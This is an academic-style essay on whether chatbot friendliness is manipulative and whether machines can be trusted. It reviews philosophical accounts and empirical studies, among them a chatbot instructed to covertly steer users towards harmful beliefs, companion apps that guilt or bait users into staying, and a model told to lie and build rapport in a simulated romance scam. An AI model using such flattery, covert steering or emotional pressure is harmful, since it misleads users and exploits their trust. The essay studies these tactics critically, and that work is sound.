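The usual counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden is an estate agent who bakes cookies before a viewing so that the house smells homely. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk takes the example from Anne Barnhill and points out that buyers may know what the agent is doing. The baking still seems manipulative. A defender of the view can reply that something remains hidden, but then needs to say what. Klenk mentions the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism and the way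 the influence was produced.

| What has to be hidden | The estate agent's baking | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| The influence itself | Not hidden, since buyers can smell it | Not hidden, since the user can read the compliments |
| Its purpose | Not hidden from buyers who know the trick | Hidden, if she doesn't know why B is so friendly |
| The mechanism | Partly hidden, since buyers may not know how much the smell sways them | Hidden, if she doesn't realise that liking B makes her think it more accurate |
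| How it was produced | Not hidden | Not hidden, since she knows that a machine wrote the words |

Open flattery can be manipulative, so the influence itself need not be hidden. A hidden mechanism is too common to be the test, because few people know how a good teacher holds their attention. A hidden purpose seems the best candidate for B, but people commonly call nagging manipulative, even when a teenager openly nags his parents for a phone.

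Alan Strudler's version, also in the encyclopedia, is easier to test. He thinks an influence is manipulative if it works only because the person doesn't know how it works. We could tell people how an influence works and see whether its effect disappears.

### An experiment on disclosure

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 American adults ask a chatbot for advice on a topic they felt unsure about. The chatbot had instructions to steer them towards a harmful belief without revealing its aim. If someone asked about managing money, for instance, it might favour high-risk decisions. The chatbot could choose from 17 tactics, including flattery.

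After the chatbot's third reply, 238 of the participants saw a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, labels marked each reply that used a tactic. Participants could click on a reply to see the relevant phrase, how it might be affecting them and what hidden aim it might serve.

Participants rated how true a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Their ratings moved 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting without the disclosures and 3.3 points with them, a reduction of 78%.

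It is unclear whether the remaining 3.3 points are influence that survived disclosure. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4 to 6.2 points, so the shift is probably real. But participants had read three replies before the warning appeared. The researchers also offered them topics they had rated low, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people rate again, whatever happens in between. A comparison group that talked to an honest chatbot would have shown how much of the shift to expect anyway.

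It is also unclear why the disclosures worked. They revealed the chatbot's tactics and its hidden aim together, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. Someone who learns that her financial adviser earns a commission will discount his advice even if he has never flattered her. So the experiment is good evidence that the chatbot's influence depended on concealing something, but not that it depended on concealing the tactics.

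Disclosure lowered participants' trust in the chatbot's good intentions from 5.0 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale, an effect of 0.84 standard deviations. It had a smaller effect, 0.52 standard deviations, on their intention to act on the chatbot's advice. Only 4.6% of their messages challenged its motives, and 40.5% showed no resistance.

An interface like this would be hard to build for B. The labels came from the chatbot's own plan for each reply, which an outside observer wouldn't have. When two of the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, they agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them. Klenk gives a reason to expect this. A sentence like "you promised to give it to me" can belong to a guilt trip or to an innocent conversation, and the words alone aren't enough to tell which. "Good question" is ambiguous in the same way.

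On the hidden-influence account, B manipulates the user if she doesn't know, and couldn't easily find out, that its developer chose its manner to win her trust. If the developer told her, the manipulation would end by definition, which seems strange if she went on overrating B. Klenk adds the moral objection that the account shifts the burden of preventing manipulation onto its victims, who have to get better at spotting it.

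### Trickery and mistakes

Robert Noggle defined manipulation in 1996 as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters less to the decision. Iago manipulates Othello in this sense by filling him with false beliefs, groundless suspicion and misplaced rage.

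Charm offensives, nagging and peer pressure are the usual counterexamples, because none of them seems to need a trick. Noggle responded with the Mistake Account, which holds that manipulation is influence that operates by inducing a mistake. He defended it in a 2025 book and restated it in an article announced in the Journal of Practical Ethics' *Forthcoming Articles & Letters* (2026). The mistake can be a faulty mental state, as in Othello's case, or an akratic choice, which is one made against one's own better judgement. Parents make an akratic choice when they buy their son a new phone to stop his nagging, even though they think he shouldn't have it. Noggle writes in his encyclopedia entry on manipulation that it remains to be seen whether the claim about akrasia will convince people.

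Whether B tricks the user depends on what its charm makes her feel and believe. Liking B doesn't seem to be a mistake, since its manner really is pleasant and people can like a song or a café without thinking it cares about them.

Gratitude is more doubtful, because we usually feel grateful to those who meant to do us good. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, asks what has happened to someone who feels grateful to a care robot. If B can't intend anything, the user's gratitude is misdirected, although she might reasonably feel it towards the people who built B. She can also be glad of B's help, since gladness doesn't depend on anyone having meant to help her.

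The clearest mistakes are beliefs, such as that B cares about her or that its warmth shows its answers are accurate. In the earlier example, rapport made her overrate B enough to follow advice she should have ignored. Charm may also misdirect her attention, so that she enjoys being told she asked a good question and doesn't notice that B never asked about her dose.

The case of unfounded distrust is harder to classify, because rapport raised the user's too-low estimate closer to the truth and so made her belief less faulty. Klenk's discussion of Othello suggests that this may not rule out manipulation. If Desdemona had been unfaithful, Othello's belief would have been true, but he could still have complained about how Iago led him to it. A defender of the Mistake Account could add that inferring accuracy from warmth is a mistake even when it happens to bring the user closer to the truth.

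Philosophers also disagree about whose standards make a mental state faulty. In Noggle's 1996 version, the influencer's own standards count. A developer who sincerely overrated B and wanted users to share that opinion would not be manipulating them, but a cynical developer who gave them the same false belief would be. Others, including Jason Hanna, consider only whether the state is in fact faulty, so they would treat both developers alike.

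### Trickery without a trickster

A chatbot may have no standards or intentions at all. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) summarises Noggle's definition as applying to an agent who *intentionally* influences someone's attitudes. If B's developer meant its charm to mislead people, the developer is the trickster, using B as a tool. But Klenk describes software that tests several designs on users and automatically adopts the one that performs best. Its owner may want only more sales and never learn that the chosen design misleads people.

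One solution is to drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional. If an influence is manipulative whenever it works by inducing a mistake, B could manipulate the user regardless of what anyone intended in designing it. But we would then need another way to exclude accidents, such as the wind turning a signpost the wrong way.

Klenk (2022) defines being manipulated instead of manipulating. On this view, a person's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. He imagines a version of the play in which Iago is a cyborg. Whatever was wrong with how Othello came by his beliefs would still be wrong, so it can't depend on what Iago is made of. This avoids the problem of missing intentions, but to apply the definition to B we would have to know whether choosing a warm tone for its effect on trust wrongs the user, which is close to what we wanted to learn from a definition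 of manipulation.

On the trickery account, B's charm is manipulative when it gives the user a false idea of B. Older versions of the account also require that somebody intended this. If the user merely enjoys B's company, the charm is not manipulative.

### Pressure and the long goodbye

On the pressure account, manipulation attaches unpleasant consequences to refusing what the manipulator wants, but not ones so bad that no reasonable person could refuse. Manipulation lies between rational persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts the most. In an example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a patient agrees to take a drug because his doctor has made it clear that she will be upset if he doesn't. He isn't convinced he needs it, but he wants to stay on good terms with her.

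Iago is a counterexample to the claim that manipulation requires pressure, because he deceives Othello without attaching a penalty to disagreement. Most philosophers who discuss pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how companion chatbots respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user in 1,200 short conversations across six apps. In the five apps marketed mainly for companionship or entertainment, an average of 37% of the replies to a goodbye used an emotional tactic to keep the user there, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Flourish, an app designed for wellbeing, used none, so companion chatbots don't inevitably use these tactics.

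They then ran experiments with more than 3,300 American adults. In one study, 1,161 people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a plain farewell or one of five replies based on those in the apps. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting. In another study, 1,137 people only read the goodbye and the reply, then rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The last column of the table gives these ratings.

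| The companion's reply | Messages sent after it | Seconds spent after it | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Begs the user to stay because it needs them | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

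De Freitas and colleagues report that engagement after the goodbye was up to 14 times higher. The ratio is large partly because almost nobody kept chatting after a plain farewell. Even the most effective reply held people for only about a minute and a half.

Statistical analysis linked the extra messages to anger and, when the companion promised one more thing, to curiosity. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the increase. Angry participants wrote more without staying longer, apparently to tell the chatbot off. These links are correlations between what people said they felt and what they did, so the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence that the replies themselves had an effect.

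This is quite different from gaining trust by being liked. The promise of one more thing delayed participants as easily after 5 minutes of chat as after 15, which suggests that the tactic needs little rapport. However, even 15 minutes is a short time to grow fond of anyone. The experiments also tested only this tactic, and they measured whether people stayed, not whether they believed anything the companion said.

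The results don't fit the pressure account neatly. Begging, which most resembles the doctor's displeasure, had the smallest effect. The promise of one more thing had by far the largest effect, but it is more like bait than pressure. It caused no detectable increase in people's intention to quit, so a company that watched only for complaints might keep using it.

The way people left is better evidence of pressure. The researchers examined 250 conversations in which participants had kept writing after one of the five tactics. About 43% of these participants replied politely, and 75% repeated that they wanted to go. One offered to talk again after eight that evening, although the companion had just pretended to restrain its user. Such people risked seeming rude if they left at once. It isn't obvious that they were acting akratically, as the Mistake Account would require, because someone who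 thinks a kind word is worth ten seconds and then gives one is following her own judgement.

B's ordinary friendliness isn't pressure, because nothing unpleasant happens if the user ignores its advice. But rapport can make pressure possible later. Once she feels on good terms with B, she may hesitate to contradict it or check its answer with a pharmacist, for the same reason the patient took his drug. On the pressure account, B would manipulate her if it used that reluctance, for example by sounding hurt when she asked for a source.

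### Indifference to reasons

Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, defines manipulation as goal-directed influence in which the means aren't chosen in order to reveal reasons to the target. He compares it to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Unlike a liar, who wants people to believe something false, a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Similarly, Klenk's manipulator needn't want anyone to make a mistake, and uses whatever means work.

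The best case for this account is a video site that recommends whatever will keep people watching. It doesn't have to hide anything or pressure anyone, and its designers may wish their users well. But the site doesn't choose videos based on whether they give viewers a reason to watch, and on Klenk's view that is enough for manipulation. He interprets "aim" as function, so the system needs no intentions. The function of the recommendations is to hold attention, just as the function of a hard-to-find cancellation page is to keep subscribers.

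The same analysis applies to a chatbot whose warmth comes from selection among alternatives. Suppose B's developer tests three openings for its answers about medicines, measuring how many users return the next day and how many can explain why B gave its advice.

| Opening | Return the next day | Can explain the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 60% |
| Praise for the question | 48% | 55% |
| What the answer depends on | 43% | 75% |

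A developer who selects for return visits will choose the praise, while one who wants to reveal reasons will choose the last opening. Klenk suggests this kind of comparison as a test. If a developer's choice differs from the one they would have made if they aimed to reveal reasons, that is a sign of indifference.

The test can miss some cases. If the last opening had also brought the most users back, both developers would have chosen it, and we could have learned nothing about their aims from the comparison. Klenk discusses Gorin's example of a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because she thinks they will win her the election. He considers her manipulative, but she would pass the test.

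Approval ratings are a mixed case, because people who rate a chatbot's replies reward clear explanations as well as compliments. An explanation of how two medicines interact may have earned high ratings because it gave people reasons, which a compliment like "Good question" doesn't do. We would therefore have to judge each feature of B separately, and its praise would count as manipulative even if its explanations did not.

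Read strictly, the definition also covers harmless courtesy. A shop assistant says good morning to put customers at ease, not to show them a reason to buy anything. One reply is that the greeting does reveal a reason to ask for help, because it shows that the assistant is ready to give it. A chatbot's greeting can do the same, but this doesn't excuse complimenting every question.

Another reply is that a habitual greeting isn't aimed at any particular belief or decision, while one that a developer picked because users then checked fewer answers is. The same greeting could then be courtesy in one chatbot and manipulation in another. That seems right, but it doesn't clear the job candidate in his smart suit of manipulation, since he certainly wears it to influence a decision. Klenk faces a similar problem with flirting, which seems to be manipulation without injustice. He answers that an injustice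 need not be serious. We could likewise accept that wearing the suit is very slightly manipulative.

Klenk worries that his account might make every generative AI system manipulative. If a language model produces each sentence only because it is likely or earns a reward, then A is as indifferent to the user's reasons as B is. Interpreting aims as functions could avoid this result. If A's developer trained it to give accurate answers and show its sources, then informing people is part of the function of A's answers, even if the company's ultimate motive is profit. But then Gorin's politician seems not to be manipulative either, because her arguments also have the function of informing voters. Klenk would have to explain why her motive matters if the company's doesn't.

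The table applies the four accounts to different kinds of friendliness, on the assumption that the selected warmth makes users overrate the chatbot and the greeting doesn't.

| Account | Warmth selected for engagement, with no disclosure | The same warmth, with its purpose disclosed | An ordinary greeting | A companion that begs the user not to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Manipulative | Not manipulative | Not manipulative | Not manipulative, if the user sees what it is doing |
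| Trickery or mistake | Manipulative, though older versions require an intention to mislead | The same, if users still overrate the chatbot | Not manipulative | Manipulative, if the user wrongly believes it needs her or stays against her better judgement |
| Pressure | Not manipulative | Not manipulative | Not manipulative | Manipulative |
| Indifference | Manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative on a strict reading | Manipulative |

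## Where philosophers and human-computer interaction researchers disagree

Two people could agree completely about B's charm and still disagree about whether anyone should build machines for people to like and trust. *Caveat usor* (2023) contrasts "trust enthusiasts", who think we should develop trustworthy AI and then trust it, with philosophers who reply that trust is possible only between people. But each field has people on both sides. Some philosophers argue that we can trust objects such as a climbing rope, and some interface researchers want chatbots to stop sounding as if they cared.

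These disagreements mix questions about words, facts and values. Experiments can show how people behave, but not what "trust" should mean or what developers owe their users.

### Can anyone trust a machine?

The modern philosophical debate began with Annette Baier, who in 1986 distinguished trust from mere reliance. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, illustrates her distinction with a lecturer whose colleague walks past his door every day at five to twelve. If the lecturer uses this as his signal to leave for class and the colleague stays home one day, the lecturer may be disappointed but has no grounds for complaint. If the colleague had promised to knock and didn't, the lecturer could feel betrayed. For Baier, only the second case involves trust, because it is the only one in which the lecturer counts on the colleague's goodwill.

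Karen Jones likewise describes trust as optimism about another's goodwill, so only things with wills can be trusted. She reads this broadly enough to include firms and government bodies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes her conclusion that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". Her view therefore rules out trust in machinery but not in every possible AI, and it allows the user to trust B's developer today.

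But trust may not require goodwill. Onora O'Neill objects that we can trust a doctor simply for her professionalism. Katherine Hawley replaces goodwill with commitment. If you eat the leftovers of a colleague who always brings too much lunch, you are only relying on her, but you can trust her to bring lunch tomorrow if the two of you have planned to share it. If we apply Hawley's account to B, we have to ask who has committed to getting drug interactions right. B can print a promise to be accurate, but a chatbot probably can't commit itself to anything, and the developer may disclaim all responsibility in its terms of service.

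Many philosophers conclude that talk of trusting AI is a category mistake, because today's machines seem to have neither goodwill nor commitments. Thomas Metzinger, who served on the expert group that wrote the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI, called the guiding idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" (quoted in *Keep Trusting*).

Nguyen replies that we can have a second kind of trust in objects, which means relying on them without thinking about whether they are reliable. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground but tests every step, so she doesn't trust it. On a pavement, she trusts the ground and walks along thinking of other things. This kind of trust is a general disposition not to question, so it comes in degrees and survives an occasional doubt. Because she has made the ground part of how she acts, she may well feel betrayed if it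 gives way, much as people feel betrayed by their own failing memory.

One could object that when we feel betrayed by a thing, we really feel betrayed by whoever made it. Nguyen answers that nobody made the ground, and that a climber with an old rope wants to know how worn the rope is, not what its manufacturer intended. Tallant takes a middle position in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't*. He agrees that people do trust objects, but thinks they are wrong to.

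Nguyen's account is awkward for anyone who advises people to check what chatbots tell them, because a user who looks up one in five of A's answers relies on A but hardly trusts it in his sense. Baier made a similar point when she compared trust to a fragile plant that may not survive an inspection of its roots. On the definition used here, a person can still trust A while checking it regularly. For questions about whether two medicines interact, Nguyen's kind of trust is probably unwise until A has a very long record.

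Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, thinks the two sides really disagree rather than just describe different things, because their views conflict on the same case. The people of Königsberg supposedly arranged part of their day around Immanuel Kant's punctual walks. Baier's view implies that they only relied on him, while Nguyen's implies that they trusted him once they stopped wondering whether he would appear.

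Viehoff proposes choosing whichever concept is more useful. He thinks either would work if everyone adopted and understood the same one. But people will keep using the word differently, and some philosophers worry that describing AI as trustworthy makes the public less vigilant and regulation seem less urgent. Viehoff points out, however, that if nobody can trust a machine, nobody can properly *distrust* one either, so the user loses a natural way to express her suspicion of B.

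This dispute is therefore mostly about words, though it includes a testable factual question. Researchers could describe the same assistant as "trustworthy" to half their participants and "reliable" to the rest, then count how often each group checked its answers. Whether an artificial agent could have goodwill is a deeper question about minds, but the user doesn't need to answer it to find out whether B knows pharmacology. Ferrario (2025) called it "somewhat disheartening" that researchers were still arguing about trust and reliance.

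### Can affective trust in a machine be warranted?

In *Emotional Cues and Misplaced Trust in Artificial Agents*, Masotti thinks that emotional cues are a sensible basis for trusting people but a bad one for trusting machines. Most people whose car had broken down on a deserted road, for example, would trust a stranger who offered help with a warm smile and a concerned voice more than one who spoke in a monotone.

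Masotti's argument starts from how emotions affect behaviour. Compassion includes some motivation to relieve another's suffering, so a person who shows it is more likely to help. Guilt works similarly. If a friend who has gossiped about you apologises in a flat voice, you have less reason to expect her to stop than if she were visibly ashamed. We then judge machines in the same way, though they can produce the same signs without the motivation. Masotti calls this missing connection the Emotions-Trustworthiness Gap.

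In Masotti's example, Alan tells a chatbot called FriendGPT about his poor mental health. It replies that hearing this hurts and that it will be there when he needs it, and Alan begins to trust it as a source of support. Masotti considers this trust misplaced because FriendGPT isn't trustworthy on any of three common accounts. It doesn't act for the right reasons, it doesn't treat Alan's reliance on it as a reason to help, and it doesn't share his values, since its makers designed it to sell subscriptions.

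That part of the argument depends on which account of trust we accept, but we can accept another part whether or not we think anyone can trust a machine. Even if FriendGPT supported Alan reliably for years, its show of compassion would not have been evidence that it would do so. Its owner could have given the same words to a much worse product, or could shut FriendGPT down the day after it promised to be there.

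Masotti's claim that people readily fall for such displays has weaker support. He relies partly on the finding that people are polite to computers, which Heyselaar failed to replicate. He also cites a study in which 30 children saw how a robot worked and went back to treating it as a playmate within minutes, but adults might respond differently. Affective empathy didn't detectably raise trust in Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, but the experiment covered only two exchanges, and Alan might talk to FriendGPT every night.

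### Relational agents

Design researchers began studying such relationships long before language models, and they mostly hoped to encourage them. In *Relational Agents*, Timothy Bickmore and Justine Cassell (2001) tested REA, an animated estate agent that asked people what kind of home they wanted. REA talked only about business with some of the 31 participants and added small talk with the others. Small talk made extroverts trust REA more but had no clear effect on introverts. In a later experiment, people's opinion of REA depended both on whether it made small talk and on whether they met it on a screen or spoke to it by phone.

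Bickmore and Rosalind Picard ran a much longer trial, described in *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships* (2005). They asked 101 people to use an exercise programme daily for a month. Some had an animated adviser called Laura, who kept to the task. Others had a version of Laura with social skills, who showed empathy and referred to earlier conversations, for example. By the end, people with the sociable Laura liked, respected and trusted her more than those with the plain version did, and were keener to go on working with her. But they did not exercise significantly more.

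Laura's advantage lasted at least a month, which is evidence against the idea that social cues lose their effect as soon as the novelty wears off. The extra trust is a problem, though, because both versions of Laura had the same expertise in exercise, so the difference in trust came from her manner. Bickmore and Picard could reply that a health programme can't help people who abandon it, and that a counsellor's bond with a client is part of the treatment. This defence is reasonable, but it needs evidence that people who stay longer become healthier, which the trial didn't provide.

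Rapport can serve other purposes just as well, including scams. In the simulated romance scam, participants trusted the language model more than the human partner, including emotionally (p = .004). When asked to try an app, 46% did so for the model, which they believed was a person, compared with 18% for the human.

In their first experiment, Jones and colleagues allowed the assistant to lie and, in the same instructions, added a line telling it to build rapport with the participant and make the participant trust it.

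### Displays that match behaviour

A developer could try to close Masotti's gap by making a chatbot's emotional displays match what it is going to do. The same idea could apply to what it has found out. Suppose 10% of the drug combinations people ask B about are dangerous, and B sounds worried about 90% of the dangerous ones but only 5% of the safe ones. When B sounds worried, the probability of danger is

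0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 0.67.

If B sounded worried about 90% of all combinations, the probability would stay at 10%. In the first case, a user who became uneasy because B sounded worried would be right to hesitate, although B feels nothing. Affective trust in a machine can therefore be warranted if the emotion it displays depends on whatever the user is counting on. Few current displays seem to meet this condition.

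Masotti doubts that matching would work well in practice. Enthusiasm may suggest commitment to an American user but not to a Japanese one. The company can also change or withdraw the chatbot at any time, so matching would not make the chatbot's promise to be there reliable. He is also sceptical of regular reminders that the chatbot has no feelings, because people may respond socially even when they know this.

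Human-computer interaction researchers are themselves divided about simulated care. Bhat and Long (2025), in *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, argue that it spreads "affective misinformation" unless the interface makes clear that the system doesn't feel. Bhat had ten conversations with each of six chatbots, using the same prompts for all six. Claude told a lonely user that she mattered, and Character.AI and Replika sometimes responded warmly to prompts about violence. Sixty conversations are enough to show that these features exist, but not what users come to believe because of them. Bhat and Long also treat the gradual appearance of text as a simulation of thought, but this example is weaker than it looks because language models do generate text piece by piece.

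In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (2024), Manzini, Keeling and colleagues are more accepting of friendliness. In their example, an AI tutor's friendly manner makes children more willing to work on their calculus without misleading them about its competence or whose interests it serves. Many users may not want more than a friendly manner. Participants in *What Makes a Good Conversation?* (2019), which predates the current generation of chatbots, saw conversational agents as tools, and one found it strange to befriend something you can order about.

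Whether a chatbot can be warm without affecting people's other beliefs is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies with the user and the task. Even if we knew the answer, a disagreement about values would remain. Suppose a lonely man fully understands that his chatbot feels nothing, but talking to it still comforts him. Someone who cares mainly about his well-being will see little wrong with this, while someone who thinks that only real care should comfort us will object even if it benefits him.

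### Is appropriate reliance enough?

In their review *Trust in Automation: Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust, not greater trust, and to be careful about turning a machine into a conversational partner. On this view, a design succeeds if people rely on the machine when it does the job well and not when it does it badly. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) adopts the same goal for today's AI agents.

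Not everyone in the field has aimed for appropriate reliance. Manzini and colleagues complain that some researchers run empirical studies to find ways to establish and maintain trust because trust leads people to adopt a technology. Developers could then use the findings to gain trust they don't deserve. Gulati and Oliver explain how the two goals can conflict. If a chatbot met the European Commission's seven requirements for trustworthy AI, people might trust it less, because it would have to be open about its errors and its use of personal data. A team that judged its work by trust scores would have a reason to hide this information, while one that aimed for appropriate reliance would want to show it, provided it helped people reject bad answers.

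Some philosophers also define success by the outcome. J. Adam Carter compares trusting to archery. A shot succeeds if it hits the target, and trusting a friend with a secret succeeds if she keeps it. Manzini and colleagues distinguish two senses of justified trust. The first requires the assistant to be trustworthy, and the second requires the user to have good evidence that it is. They think that the first is what ultimately matters, but that users can only act on the second.

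A related dispute is whether we can appropriately trust an AI system that nobody can explain. According to Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Sam Baron thinks we can if we have a sound inductive basis, while Fan thinks the system's opacity rules this out. Robertson considers Baron's case stronger than Fan allows. If Fan were right, even a long record would not be enough to make A an appropriate object of trust.

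Some people judge trust by its outcomes, and others by how it arises. To see how much these views differ, imagine two clinics that each use an AI assistant. Patients at the first can see how often the assistant has been right, while patients at the second trust the assistant because it is charming. At first, both assistants get 90 out of 100 answers right, and patients follow all their advice. If a decision counts as appropriate when a patient follows right advice or rejects wrong advice, both clinics score 90.

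Then an update cuts each assistant's accuracy to 60%. Patients at the first clinic notice the change, start checking and reject 20 of the 40 wrong answers, so their clinic scores 80. Patients at the second clinic still follow every answer, so theirs scores 60. Lee and See would prefer the first clinic too, because they want trust to change with a machine's capabilities. Much of the apparent conflict disappears if we measure outcomes over a long enough period.

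But suppose the second clinic starts testing its assistant constantly and makes it colder whenever accuracy falls, so that patients become wary, check more and also score 80. Their trust now changes with the assistant's trustworthiness, so it even meets Jacovi and colleagues' causal definition of warranted trust. But the patients don't know why they have become wary.

This clinic should satisfy anyone who cares only about appropriate reliance, but not someone who agrees with Sunstein that influence should respect people's capacity for deliberation. The objection is that the clinic adjusts its patients' feelings when it could simply tell them that accuracy has fallen. If it explained what the cold tone meant, patients could understand it as a warning, and the objection would mostly disappear.

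The clinics' scores are now equal, so the remaining disagreement is about values. With real chatbots, the disagreement is still largely about facts, since we don't know how well users adjust trust gained through charm when a system gets worse.

### Who is being trusted?

A user who says she trusts an AI assistant may mean the software, the company behind it, or both. Manzini and colleagues argue that justified trust depends on whether each is competent and aligned with the user's values and interests.

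| | Competence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant** | Can B recognise a dangerous combination? | Does B put her safety before a longer conversation? |
| **Developer** | Can the company test B's medical answers properly? | Does the company gain if she buys a particular drug? |

An assistant may not deserve trust because it is incompetent or because its developer's interests conflict with the user's. Manzini and colleagues describe a medical assistant that learned from a Reddit forum where laypeople discuss illness. Its developers may want to help, but its advice is unsafe. In another example, a user thinks of her assistant as a trusted friend who books holidays to suit her, but it favours airlines and hotels that have paid for access. This assistant does what its developer intended, so making it more competent wouldn't solve the problem.

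Manzini and colleagues all worked at Google DeepMind or Google Research, but they want users' trust to rest on evidence from the assistant's design, the company's practices and outside regulators, rather than on a developer's word that its intentions are good. They compare this to a hospital, where a patient who knows nothing about her doctor's motives can still be confident of decent treatment because of professional standards and the law.

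Gulati and Oliver, who compare chatbots to salespeople, are more pessimistic. They think the objectives that companies give chatbots rarely align with users' well-being. They don't measure how often the two align, and they call for research on the gap between how trustworthy chatbots seem and how well they meet ethical standards. Alignment may depend on who pays for the chatbot. A health service that provides an assistant to reduce hospital admissions has different incentives from a company that sells advertising. The comparison to salespeople is most useful as a starting assumption, which a user could drop given good evidence about a particular company.

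Comparing chatbots to salespeople may even be too kind, since customers usually know that a salesperson is selling something. *Fake Friends and Sponsored Ads* (Erickson, 2025) introduced the "fake friend dilemma" to describe chatbots that exploit people's trust for purposes such as advertising. *The Fake Friend Dilemma* (Erickson, 2026) extends the idea to any AI agent that appears supportive while pursuing goals that conflict with the user's. The harms it lists include covert advertising, political propaganda, nudging and surveillance. If people are harmed mainly because they don't know about these goals, disclosure should help a great deal. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, disclosing a chatbot's tactics and hidden aim removed most of its influence.

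Ferrario, Termine and Facchini, in *Social Misattributions in Conversations with Large Language Models*, think that users also trust the social role a chatbot seems to occupy. They imagine an insect specialist who has to teach music history, and whose students take him for an expert because he plays the clarinet and speaks confidently. Similarly, a few fluent replies about medicines may lead the user to treat B as a doctor. Murray Shanahan and colleagues had suggested that thinking of chatbots as playing roles would protect people from attributing human qualities to them. Ferrario and colleagues argue that engaging with these roles causes the mistake. This disagreement is factual, so an experiment could test whether people who think of B as playing a doctor trust its medical advice less.

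Some proposals would place obligations on companies regardless of what users believe about the software. In *AI and Trust*, Schneier warns of a different category error from Metzinger's. He expects people to mistake AI services for friends, and companies to exploit the confusion. He wants governments to regulate the organisations that control AI. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, argues that conversational agents should have a fiduciary duty to their users, like the duty of a lawyer or doctor to act in a client's interests. A chatbot whose maker had taken money from payday lenders would have to disclose this before advising anyone on a business loan. Erickson adds that the law could impose the duty on companies instead of chatbots, which answers the objection that a tool can't owe anyone loyalty.

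He bases the duty on human-like design, because a chatbot that presents itself as an attentive adviser invites people to depend on it. But a user may follow a curt chatbot's advice about her medicines as readily as a warm one's, and its developer shouldn't owe her less because of its manner. It would make more sense to base the duty on giving advice, and to treat a warm manner as a reason for closer scrutiny.

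This dispute is more about facts for some companies than for others. Contracts, training objectives and internal tests could show whether B's developer profits when users make bad decisions. What the developer owes users is a question of values, and people who favour a duty of loyalty may still disagree about what it requires. For example, Erickson thinks a loyal assistant asked for help choosing a vape could give the information and warn of the risks, but others might expect it to refuse.
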